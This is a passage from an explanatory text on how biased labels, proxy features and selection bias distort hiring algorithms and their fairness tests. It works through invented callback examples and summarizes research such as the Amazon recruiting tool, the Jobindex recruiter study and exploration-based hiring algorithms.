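| Without the hobby | 270 | 30 | 203 of 300 (68%) | Select |

The classifier has no record of anyone's group, yet it rejects 270 of the 300 middling applicants in group B. The hobby is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the protected characteristic. The classifier also rejects 30 people in group A because they share the hobby, although the recruiters had treated them fairly. A somewhat weaker proxy would have done no harm in this example. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A listed the hobby, the callback rate among those applicants would be 51%, and the classifier would select everyone with a middling résumé.

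A real résumé, however, contains many weak clues that an algorithm can combine. To find out how much they reveal, Parasurama and Sedoc trained models to guess applicants' gender from 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms (*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, 2021). They paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar experience and similar skills, which left 348,000 résumés and kept the models from simply relying on men and women having different occupations.

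Each model's score is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that it correctly identifies which is which when given one man's résumé and one woman's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A simple model that counts words scored 0.85 on complete résumés. Removing names, email addresses and links reduced the score to 0.78, and removing hobbies and words such as "waitress" reduced it to 0.75. But a more advanced language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Its most useful words included "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet" and "volunteered" for women.

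Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the words that revealed gender. After 10,000 deletions the advanced model scored 0.72, and after 40,000 it scored 0.54, close to guessing. They did not retrain the model after each deletion, so a new model might have found clues the old one had not used. They also trained a second model to predict callbacks, and found that they could reduce the gender score to about 0.7 before the callback predictions got worse. That test used the recruiters' decisions as the right answers. If those decisions were biased, some of the accuracy lost beyond that point may have come from copying the bias.

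The best-known case of proxies in hiring is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported, citing five people familiar with the project, that the company had trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral towards the terms it had found, but other terms could still have served as proxies for gender. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

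It is less clear that biased labels were the cause. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited*, describe the training labels as managers' past hiring decisions and add that Amazon had deliberately left gender out of the model. Dastin's article, which they cite, mentions only patterns in past résumés. A model that learned what a typical past applicant looked like could have favoured men because most applicants were men, even if no manager had discriminated. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so it had faults besides gender bias.

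Controlled experiments can separate these causes better. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images, and changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. This is the model with an upgrade rate of zero. They also varied the strength of the proxies, for example by adding a noisy copy of the protected characteristic as a feature. They changed only the data used for training and tuning, and tested the classifiers on the original labels. Label bias combined with proxies was far more harmful than having few members of the disadvantaged group in the training data. None of the datasets contains hiring decisions, and the original labels may have had biases of their own, but the result fits the hobby example because a classifier that isn't given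 group membership needs proxies to apply a bias to one group in particular.

Age is especially hard to hide, because the long work history that reveals it is also something an employer can fairly take into account.

### When recruiters have seen an algorithm's advice

So far, the labels have come from people who decided without an algorithm's recommendations. Many recruiters now see such recommendations before deciding, and their decisions may become training data for the next algorithm.

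Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far such advice changes decisions. They analyzed 1,526 résumé-screening tasks for 16 occupations, completed by 528 people in the United States who were recruited online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and all four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates had male names.

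Participants did the first task without advice. In the others, they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them in advance. Some were neutral, some moderately biased and some completely one-sided. For the moderate level, the researchers copied the racial preferences that three real language models showed when ranking résumés, and also tested the reverse preferences. Since participants had to choose three people, they had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated chance that they favoured the white candidates, with the share of recommendations favouring those candidates in brackets.

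| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Always favour the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched the recommendations, with no statistically significant differences. They resisted one-sided advice a little. Even people who said the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status first seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was significant.

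The experiment probably made it easy to follow advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant gave up little by accepting a recommendation, and nobody was going to work with the people chosen. Most participants were not experienced recruiters. But if an employer stored decisions like these as labels, those labels would largely reflect the first algorithm's recommendations, and a second algorithm would learn them as if they were human judgements. The straight-line relation would no longer hold, because a recruiter's errors would depend on the algorithm's score and therefore on everything in the résumé that affects it.

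Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, behaved differently. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an algorithm listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through this list first or go straight to searching the database. The search results did not show names, photographs or gender. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. They then divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men, much as in an impact ratio.

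- When recruiters ignored the list, the ratio was 0.81.
- If Jobindex had simply contacted the algorithm's top candidates, it would have been 0.70.
- When recruiters looked at the list and then searched for themselves, it was 0.85.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm together were fairer than either alone. The evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm is fairly strong, because it holds within the same jobs. Where recruiters consulted the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while the candidates they contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Even among candidates taken from the list, the ratio rose to 0.79.

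The evidence that seeing the list made recruiters fairer is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the others anyway. The gap is also small. The paper's text gives it as 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by only 0.041. The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses could lower the ratio even if every recruiter was fair.

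The results may differ because Jobindex's recruiters had more freedom. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose from five candidates within four minutes, while Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database and viewed about 106 CVs per job. In both settings, though, the stored decision may differ from the one the same person would have made without the list.

Jobindex also trained its algorithm on a label that can differ from what an employer wants to measure. The company does not know who gets hired, so it used replies from candidates its recruiters had contacted. A positive reply shows interest in a job, not ability to do it well. Replies exist only for people a recruiter chose to contact, and 71% of them never answered. Jobindex did not retrain the algorithm during the study. If it retrained the algorithm now, some of the new labels would come from candidates the old algorithm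 had put forward.

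## How biased labels distort the fairness test

A classifier trained on biased callbacks is usually tested on callbacks from the same recruiters. Two classifiers for the invented pool of 2,000 applicants show how this can distort the fairness test. In that pool, recruiters called back all 300 deserving applicants in group A but only 200 of the 300 in group B.

One classifier copies the recruiters exactly, so it selects the 300 people in group A and the 200 in group B whom they called back. The other is fair and selects only the 600 deserving applicants, including all of them. The table shows how both score against each set of labels. Accuracy is the share of applicants whose decision matches the label.

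| | Copy, recorded labels | Copy, deserved labels | Fair classifier, recorded labels | Fair classifier, deserved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| True positive rate, group A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, group B | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, group A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, group B | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
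| Impact ratio for group B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An employer could calculate only the columns for recorded labels. In those columns, the copy has a perfect score and satisfies equalized odds exactly, although it rejects a third of the deserving applicants in group B. The fair classifier appears to make 100 mistakes. Its false positive rate is 100 / 800, or 12.5%, in group B and zero in group A, so it fails equalized odds. Everyone it selected in group A had received a callback, but only two thirds of those it selected in group B had, so a tester might well conclude that it applied a lower standard to group B.

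Both wrong verdicts come from the 100 deserving applicants in group B whom recruiters passed over. Because their recorded label is negative, rejecting them counts as correct and selecting them counts as a false positive.

A developer who tried to fix the fair classifier's apparent fault could do harm. Selecting about 88 undeserving applicants in group A would equalize the false positive rates and let the classifier pass the test, but group B's impact ratio would fall from 1 to 0.77. The developer could instead make the classifier reject the overlooked applicants in group B again, but if their résumés look like those of the other deserving applicants, it will have to reject some of those applicants too. Requiring equalized odds on biased labels can therefore rule out the classifier that is best on the true labels, as *Recovering from Biased Data* explains.

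### When the test still catches a biased classifier

A classifier that reproduces the recruiters' refusals exactly is an extreme case. This is possible only if the refusals follow a pattern in the applications, for example if recruiters rejected everyone in group B with a gap in their work history. Random errors have a different effect.

In the earlier example with strong, middling and weak résumés, a classifier with a cut-off of one half selects everyone with a strong or middling résumé in group A, but only the 100 people with strong résumés in group B. On the recorded labels, its true positive rate is 100% in group A and 60 / 200, or 30%, in group B, so the test reveals a large gap. The 30% is also the correct rate for group B, because the classifier selects 90 of the 300 deserving applicants there.

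In that example, recruiters overlooked the same share of deserving applicants at every résumé level. The people they called back in group B are therefore a representative sample of the deserving, and give the right true positive rate for any classifier that uses only the résumé and the group. The false positive rate is still wrong, at 5% instead of 1.4%, because the people with a negative label include overlooked applicants. If recruiters give no undeserved callbacks,

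recorded false positive rate = [(1 − s) × b × t + (1 − b) × f] / (1 − s × b).

Here b is the share of the group who deserve a callback, s is the share of deserved callbacks that recruiters give, and t and f are the classifier's true and false positive rates on the deserved labels. For the fair classifier in group B, b is 0.3, s is 2/3, t is 1 and f is 0, which gives 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%. The recorded rate rises with t, so a classifier that finds more of the deserving applicants seems to make more mistakes.

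Equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, is therefore safer than equalized odds when recruiters' errors are random and all in one direction. *Recovering from Biased Data* finds that the best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on labels with that kind of bias. But the copy satisfies it too, because its errors follow the recruiters' pattern. Undeserved callbacks also distort the recorded true positive rates. If recruiters had called back 70 undeserving applicants in group A, the fair classifier would reject them. Its recorded true positive rate would then be 300 / 370, or 81%, in group A and 100% in group B, so it would again seem to favour group B.

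Researchers generally can't tell from the recorded labels alone which kind of error recruiters made, but they could still put bounds on the true rates if they knew the maximum number of wrong labels.

### Measures that do not use labels

The impact ratio does detect the copy. It is 0.67 whichever labels the tester has, because it depends only on how many people the classifier selects in each group. Favier and colleagues explain that label bias changes the labels, not the applicants or their applications. A given classifier therefore makes the same decisions on the biased data as on fair data, and any measure based only on those decisions stays the same.

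Measures that compare decisions with labels, such as accuracy, equalized odds and equal opportunity, inherit the labels' bias. Bakalar and colleagues also include calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Of the 21 main measures of fair hiring that Fabris and colleagues list, nine are conditional on the label. One of the nine treats a classifier as fair if its decisions reveal no more about applicants' groups than the labels do, so a classifier that copies the labels passes automatically.

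Another measure on the list tests the recruiters by estimating how much group membership helps predict the label once the rest of the résumé is known. A large effect may indicate label bias, but it may also come from a qualification missing from the data.

A measure can preserve bias if a classifier that reproduced every label would always get a perfect score, because the measure then rewards copying whatever bias the labels contain. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) takes this criterion from Wachter and colleagues (2020).

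The impact ratio still has the two weaknesses that Hardt and colleagues found in demographic parity. It can't show whether the classifier chose the right people, and a ratio of 1 is the right target only if both groups deserve callbacks at the same rate.

### The same models on fair and biased test sets

Nobody can score a real hiring classifier against the labels candidates deserved, so Legast and colleagues created data with both fair and biased labels. They took records of students whose results differed little by sex, treated the original results as fair, and then added bias to them.

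One dataset covered 649 students on a Portuguese course. The other two covered online courses, with 7,040 students in science and technology and 7,632 in social science. The label was whether the student passed. Male students passed slightly less often than female students, by at most 5.7 percentage points, so Legast and colleagues treated them as the disadvantaged group. They also made a second version of the Portuguese dataset, removing some girls who had passed so that boys and girls were equal in number and had equal pass rates.

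To add label bias, they subtracted a penalty from every male student's score, added random noise to all the scores, and applied the pass mark again. The penalty ranged from zero to half the range of scores. Unlike the random errors in the example above, a small penalty mainly changes the results of male students who had only just passed.

They also created three kinds of selection bias:

- **Random selection:** they removed male students at random.
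- **Self-selection:** they removed male students with low scores more often than those with high scores, as if weaker candidates from one group were less likely to apply.
- **Malicious selection:** they removed male students who had passed and female students who had failed.

The researchers trained three types of model on the biased data, either without correction or with one of eight methods for reducing bias. They then scored each model on two versions of the test set, one with the same bias as the training data and one without it.

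Consistency, one of the five measures, compares each person's prediction with the predictions for the five most similar people, ignoring sex when judging similarity. The inequality index, another of the five, measures how unevenly a model distributes benefits, where a wrongly rejected person gets the least and a wrongly accepted person the most. The table shows how the measures changed when the test set was biased.

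| Measure | Uses labels? | Effect of label bias | Effect of selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | No | None | The most vulnerable measure |
| Consistency | No | None | Smaller change |
| Equalized odds gap | Yes | Changed | Smaller change |
| Accuracy | Yes | Changed | Changed |
| Inequality index | Yes | Changed, always making models look fairer | Changed |

As expected from the reasoning above, label bias changed only the measures that use labels. Selection bias affected all five, so choosing a measure without labels doesn't protect a tester from it, although the errors didn't become as large as with label bias. Self-selection made models look fairer in their selection rates than they were, because the male students left in the test set were unusually strong. Malicious selection had the opposite effect, because it left too few male students who deserved to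 pass.

Selection bias distorted the fairness tests more than it harmed the models. When data was plentiful and the features were informative, models trained on selectively incomplete records still predicted well on the fair test set unless the bias was extreme. When the most useful features were removed, both self-selection and malicious selection made models less fair. Random removal had almost no effect on models trained on the two large datasets.

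#### How the ranking of corrections changed

The biased test sets were also misleading about which correction worked best. For the science and technology course with label bias, the two best methods on the fair test set were versions of reject option classification. This method changes a model's least confident decisions, accepting members of the disadvantaged group and rejecting members of the other. One version aims for equal selection rates and the other for equal true positive rates. On the biased test set, both seemed to do poorly on fairness and accuracy.

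Three other methods looked good on the biased test set but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair one: massaging, which changes the labels of borderline training examples; deleting the protected characteristic; and adjusting predictions to satisfy equalized odds.

A method that corrects label bias makes the model disagree with the biased labels where those labels are wrong. Legast and colleagues conclude that a model that does well on the fair labels must do badly on the biased ones, at least on measures that use labels. But a bad model will also do badly on the biased labels, so a developer can't find the best method by reversing the ranking those labels produce.

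The ranking also depends on the data. Men made up 82% of the science and technology course, so the penalty affected most of the labels. Across all the experiments, deleting the protected characteristic was often among the best methods, and it harmed accuracy only when label bias affected most of the dataset. The data favoured deletion because sex was almost unrelated to the original results. Legast and colleagues expect that it would have worked less well with stronger proxies.

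With malicious selection, massaging and the version of reject option classification that aims for equal selection rates now discriminated against women, although the biased test set showed an improvement in fairness. These harmful methods included one that had been among the best for label bias. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence so that the groups' weighted base rates match, improved both fairness and accuracy on the fair test set. On the biased test set, it seemed to lower accuracy without making selection rates more equal.

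These experiments tested one type of bias at a time, on students rather than job applicants, and the original results may already have been biased. They show how far a test can mislead when the bias is known, but not how large the error is in hiring. Sariola and colleagues investigated that error using employers' responses to fictitious older and younger applicants.

#### Labels that make a test look too precise

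*False Confidence* (2026), a study of programs that outline the neck bones in medical scans, suggests another way labels can mislead. On 76 test images, one program's outlines scored about 0.89 for overlap with experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Compared with another program's outlines instead, they scored about 0.97. The two programs had learned partly from the same expert labels, so their outlines resembled each other more than they resembled the experts' outlines.

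The scores also varied about four times less within each group. The measured difference between age groups shrank but became statistically significant because the scores were so much less noisy. A tester could have become more confident in a less accurate comparison. Something similar might happen in hiring if recruiters followed one algorithm's advice and their decisions then became the labels for testing another.

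### Is there a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

Many researchers have concluded that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, describes the usual argument, which treats fairness as a constraint. The developer looks for the most accurate classifier among those that meet some standard of fairness, and that classifier can't be more accurate than the best one overall.

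The argument is valid for any fixed set of labels, but its practical meaning depends on whether the labels are correct. If the labels are the recruiters' decisions, the most accurate classifier is the one that copies those decisions. The next table starts with that classifier and selects more people from group B, while the selections in group A stay the same.

| People selected in group B | Impact ratio | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on deserved labels |
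|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 who received callbacks | 0.67 | 100% | 95% |
| Those 200 and 50 overlooked deserving applicants | 0.83 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Those 200 and all 100 overlooked deserving applicants | 1.00 | 95% | 100% |
| Those 200 and 100 undeserving applicants | 1.00 | 95% | 90% |

In the first three rows, as the impact ratio rises, accuracy falls on the recorded labels but increases on the deserved ones. Accuracy appears to fall only because the recorded labels count selecting the overlooked applicants as a mistake. The last row shows that a better impact ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. Its results on the recorded labels match those of the row above, but on the deserved labels the classifier above is perfect and this one makes 200 mistakes.

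Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, showed this reversal in simulations. They used synthetic data and COMPAS, a set of reoffending records from a Florida county. For COMPAS, they treated the original labels as correct, removed records until the groups had equal base rates, and then created a second, biased set of labels. They trained ordinary classifiers and several designed to equalize selection rates, and measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalizes both wrong selections and missed ones.

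The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the biased labels, as in earlier research. On the unbiased labels, they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on the same biased data, and their advantage grew as the label bias increased. Favier and colleagues explain that equalizing selection rates helped because the original data had equal base rates and label bias doesn't affect the measurement of selection rates, so equal selection rates were still the right target.

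If the true labels are equal between groups, it is unsurprising that a more equal classifier can be more accurate. Wick and colleagues admit that their argument may therefore appear "to beg the question", but reply that a fair classifier is not necessarily accurate. For example, one that selects people at random is fair by their measure but useless to an employer. Their experiments therefore show that fairness and accuracy can improve together, but not that they always will.

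A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. This is slightly unfair to the COMPAS experiment, which began with real records, but the label bias was artificial. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) offers some evidence from people's actual judgements. It uses an existing dataset of 856 records in which people had predicted how students would do at school. The students' real results provided a second set of labels, which probably had less bias.

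Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on the human predictions with a range of fairness methods. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when they also tested the classifiers on human predictions, but the two rose together when they tested on the students' real results. The methods with the better trade-off on the human predictions did worse on the real results. The dataset is small, and exam results can reflect unequal opportunities, but the reversal doesn't depend on simulated errors.

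All of this assumes that the groups have equal, or nearly equal, deserved base rates. Wick and colleagues and Legast and colleagues call this assumption "we're all equal", but Favier and colleagues use that name for their assumption about people with the same relevant record. When Wick and colleagues used COMPAS data with unequal base rates, enforcing equal selection rates reduced accuracy even on the labels they treated as correct, and improved it only once they had added enough label bias.

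An employer can't tell from its own records whether the trade-off is real. Suppose that in the invented pool only 200 people in group B deserved a callback and the recruiters had judged everyone correctly. Selecting more of group B to raise the impact ratio to 1 would then mean selecting 100 undeserving people, and true accuracy would fall from 100% to 95%. The trade-off would be real, but the employer's database would be the same as before, with 300 callbacks in group A and 200 in group B.

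## How convenience samples change who is counted

So far, the invented pool has contained everyone it should, with 1,000 applicants in each group. An employer's records are never this complete. They leave out people who didn't see the advertisement, didn't apply or didn't get past an earlier filter, and those people may differ from the ones who remain, a problem called selection bias.

### Where people drop out

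An employer first loses potential applicants when it advertises the job. Fabris and colleagues cite several studies in which advertisers ran neutral campaigns, but online platforms favoured users who were likely to click, which skewed the audience along gender and racial stereotypes. A campaign on a site popular with young people will also miss many older workers.

The advertiser can find out who saw the advertisement, but not who was online and didn't see it. It might learn that 70% of the audience were men without knowing whether men were more likely than women to see the advertisement. Racial skew is even harder to measure on Facebook, which does not break audiences down by race. Researchers who studied it there had to build their own target audiences from North Carolina voter records.

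Some people who see the advertisement decide not to apply. Unrealistic requirements put off people who lack one or two of them, and Fabris and colleagues report that this effect can be stronger in disadvantaged groups. Stereotypically male wording can make a job less attractive to women. Women also tend to look for work within a smaller area than men. Inaccessible application systems discourage disabled people.

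Filters remove more people before anyone reads their applications closely. Recruiters searching a database often look for particular certificates and keywords, which excludes people who have the right skills but an unusual background. Job sites also have more data on frequent users. Someone who rarely logs in may have an incomplete profile, rank low in searches and stop using the site, which leaves even less data about people like them.

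In the last step, an employer or software vendor shares its files. Kline, Rose and Walters found that bias varied widely between companies, so one company's records could greatly overstate or understate bias among employers in general. Companies also choose whether to share, and one that fears what researchers might find has a reason not to.

### How the impact ratio can miss biased recruiters

In the full pool, recruiters called back 300 people in group A and 200 in group B, and the problem was visible in the impact ratio of 0.67. Now suppose the advertisement lists many requirements, and half of the 700 undeserving people in group B believe they must meet them all and don't apply. Everyone else applies as before, and the recruiters make the same decisions.

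| | Group A | Group B, full pool | Group B, after half of the undeserving stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Deserve a callback | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Receive a callback | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% | 30.8% |

Group B's selection rate is now about 1.03 times group A's. The New York rule, which divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group, would give group B a score of 1 and group A 0.975. By either measure the recruiters appear fair, although they still reject a third of the deserving applicants in group B.

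But a fair classifier now looks biased. If it selects exactly the deserving applicants, it selects 300 of the 650 people in group B (46%) and 30% of group A, so group A's impact ratio is 0.65. Testing for equalized odds on the recorded labels wouldn't help. A classifier that copies the recruiters still satisfies equalized odds perfectly, while the fair classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 100 / 450, or 22%, in group B and zero in group A. A tester who used both measures would approve the biased classifier and reject the fair one.

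The arithmetic is correct, and the selection rates accurately describe the people who applied. But fair recruiters would be unlikely to select both groups at equal rates, because 46% of one group's applicants deserve a callback, compared with 30% of the other's.

Selection can also make fair recruiters look biased. Suppose that everyone undeserving applies, but half of the 300 deserving people in group B never see the advertisement. Recruiters who call back every deserving applicant would select 150 of 850 people in group B, or 17.6%, for an impact ratio of 0.59. Group B lost opportunities before the recruiters were involved, so retraining the recruiters would not help.

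### How selection changes the odds

Favier and colleagues worked out what selection does to the labels a classifier learns from. In their model, the labels are correct but some people are missing. Take the people in one group who have the same résumé, and let p be the share who deserve a callback. Let k₁ be the chance that a deserving person ends up in the data, and k₀ the chance that an undeserving person does. Of all the people with this résumé, a share k₁ × p are deserving and in the data, and a share k₀ × (1 − p) are undeserving and in the data. Let q be the deserving share among those who remain. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

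q / (1 − q) = (k₁ / k₀) × p / (1 − p).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, the number of deserving people for each undeserving one. Selection therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, k₁ / k₀, for every résumé in the group and for the group as a whole. In the example, every deserving person in group B applied and half of the undeserving did, so the odds doubled from 300/700 to 300/350.

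Missing records distort the odds only when deserving and undeserving people are missing at different rates. If the rates are equal, the factor is 1, and an employer with few records from group B may still have an accurate picture of the group, apart from sampling noise.

The relation also gives a test. If equally qualified people deserve the same chance whatever their group, the two groups' odds should differ by a constant factor across all résumés. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with another invented dataset:

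| Degree | Men, positive to negative labels | Women, positive to negative labels | Women's odds divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's | 30 to 40 | 10 to 20 | 2/3 |
| Doctorate | 10 to 10 | 20 to 30 | 2/3 |

Nobody with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label, which is consistent with selection bias. Label bias would produce a straight-line relation between the two groups' chances, and these figures do not have one.

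The test is hard to use in practice because it needs accurate chances for each kind of résumé, and a real file may well have both kinds of bias at once. The constant factor also can't show which group the selection affected, because losing unsuccessful men more often changes it in the same way as losing successful women more often. Like the label-bias model, this one assumes a person's chance of being missing depends only on their group and deserved label. An applicant who drops out because of a long commute, which a résumé may reveal, does not fit that assumption.

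### Why a correct model can show a gap

Favier and colleagues prove that a model that scores every résumé correctly will often give two groups different average scores on a selected sample, even if the groups were equally deserving before selection.

The example with strong, middling and weak résumés shows why. The correct model's score for each kind of résumé is the share of people in the full pool with that kind of résumé who deserve a callback. This share is the same in both groups. Suppose again that half of the people in group B who don't deserve a callback stay away, whatever their résumé.

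| Résumé | Correct score | Group A | Group B, full pool | Group B, in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Middling | 70% | 300 | 300 | 255 |
| Weak | 0% | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Average score | | 30% | 30% | 40.6% |

The model treats the two groups identically, but its average score in the data is over ten points higher for group B because most of the people who stayed away had weak résumés. In general, the chance that someone with a given résumé enters the data is k₀ + (k₁ − k₀) × p. If k₁ is larger than k₀, this chance rises with p, so the sample contains too many people with high scores and the average goes up. If k₁ is smaller, the average goes down.

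The theorem covers cases where selection raises one group's average and either lowers the other's or leaves it unchanged. In these cases, if the groups had equal base rates before selection, a gap will remain however large the dataset is, unless a group's résumés reveal nothing about who deserves a callback. If selection moves both averages in the same direction, the gap may disappear.

A developer who removes the gap will therefore make the model worse, because equalizing the average scores in this example would mean lowering correct scores in group B or raising correct scores in group A. Favier and colleagues use this to explain part of Wick, Panda and Tristan's simulations, in which most of the fairness methods worked under label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. The one method that avoided this measured its gap on a separate, unbiased set of people and did not need their labels.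 Knowing who belongs in the population can thus be enough to avoid overcorrection, but employers rarely know who could have applied.

Their experiments, on artificial data, support only part of the theory. As they expected, a method that trains a classifier to keep a second model from predicting group membership did best overall under label bias and did poorly under selection bias. Reweighing, which in theory suits selection bias, did worse than expected. They suspect the type of classifier they used caused this, but could not explain the result.

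### Outcomes that exist only for the accepted

Some people are in the data but have no recorded outcome. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a university that wants to admit students with high potential. The university can't observe potential, so it relies on grades, which may be biased by discrimination. It also sees grades only for the students it admitted. Similarly, an employer that wants to predict job performance has no performance data for the applicants it rejected.

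These selective labels make some mistakes much harder to correct than others. Suppose an employer hires only people whose estimated chance of doing well is above 50%. If it overestimates a type of applicant, it will hire several, see them struggle and revise its estimate. If it estimates another type's chance at 40% when it is really 70%, it will hire none of them and never get the data to correct the estimate, even if it retrains its model every year on the latest hires.

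Developers sometimes deal with missing outcomes by counting everyone who was not interviewed as a failure, or by predicting the recruiter's decision instead of the outcome. Both approaches treat a rejection as evidence that the applicant was weak. A more careful method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. If an employer accepted one in 20 applicants of a certain type, each accepted applicant of that type counts as 20. The estimates become unstable when the chance of acceptance is small, and the method fails when it is zero.

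Rateike and colleagues build on earlier work showing that a decision-maker in this position must explore by giving every applicant some chance of acceptance. Their method also learns from the applications of rejected people, which have no outcomes but show what the whole pool looks like. In their experiments, the method learned more stably than a previous one that used only accepted people. They assume, however, that true potential is equally distributed between groups.

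### An algorithm that explores

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines what exploration might do in hiring, using the records of a large American company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of the applicants, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

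The researchers trained two algorithms on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and then had each choose applicants from the following 16 months. Both estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. The standard algorithm chose the people with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of hiring + 1.96 × uncertainty.

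The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for people whose combination of education, experience and other characteristics is rare in the training data. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated chance of 10%, but the bonus is 2 points for one and 8 for the other. The standard algorithm ranks them equally, while the exploring algorithm scores them at 12% and 18% and ranks the second higher. Observing the second applicant's outcome would then reduce both the uncertainty about similar people and their bonus.

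| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Estimated share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The standard algorithm selected less than half the share of Black and Hispanic people that the recruiters did, while the exploring algorithm selected more than double. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm's data, its share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also tried a quota that made the standard algorithm's selections match the make-up of the applicant pool. With the quota, the estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. They attribute this to having to choose a fixed number of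 people from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, whether or not the batch contained strong candidates.

The study used old records rather than a live trial, so its own results are affected by selective labels. If an algorithm chose someone the recruiters had rejected, nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. The 32% and 27% are estimates that give extra weight to similar applicants who were interviewed. They could be too high if recruiters turned down weak applicants for reasons missing from the data.

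Li and colleagues could check whether recruiters were good at spotting hidden weaknesses because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had this skill, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The researchers also looked at borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. The company hired 8.5% of the borderline applicants with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The comparison is also between the upper and lower halves of the scores, so it can't confirm the 27% estimated for the algorithm's top choices.

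Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning during the 16 months, partly because both could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed. In a further simulation, the researchers gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm learned this quickly, but the standard algorithm took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers instead lowered the quality of minority applicants, the exploring algorithm soon selected far fewer of them, which a quota would not have allowed.

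Exploration fills in missing labels but does not correct biased ones. The label here recorded whether the company decided to hire an applicant and the applicant accepted. If the company's interviewers had discriminated against a group, the exploring algorithm would have recorded few hires from that group and gradually selected fewer applicants from it. Performance ratings might have provided a check, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had one, and managers can also be biased.

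### Where public hiring data come from

Few researchers have access to records this detailed. Most use a small number of existing datasets, and the 20 that Fabris and colleagues list have very different origins.

| Origin | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' files | Résumés sent to eight American IT firms | People who did not apply, and all other employers |
| Job sites | Search results covering 855,000 candidates on three American sites | People who do not post a résumé, and any hiring decision |
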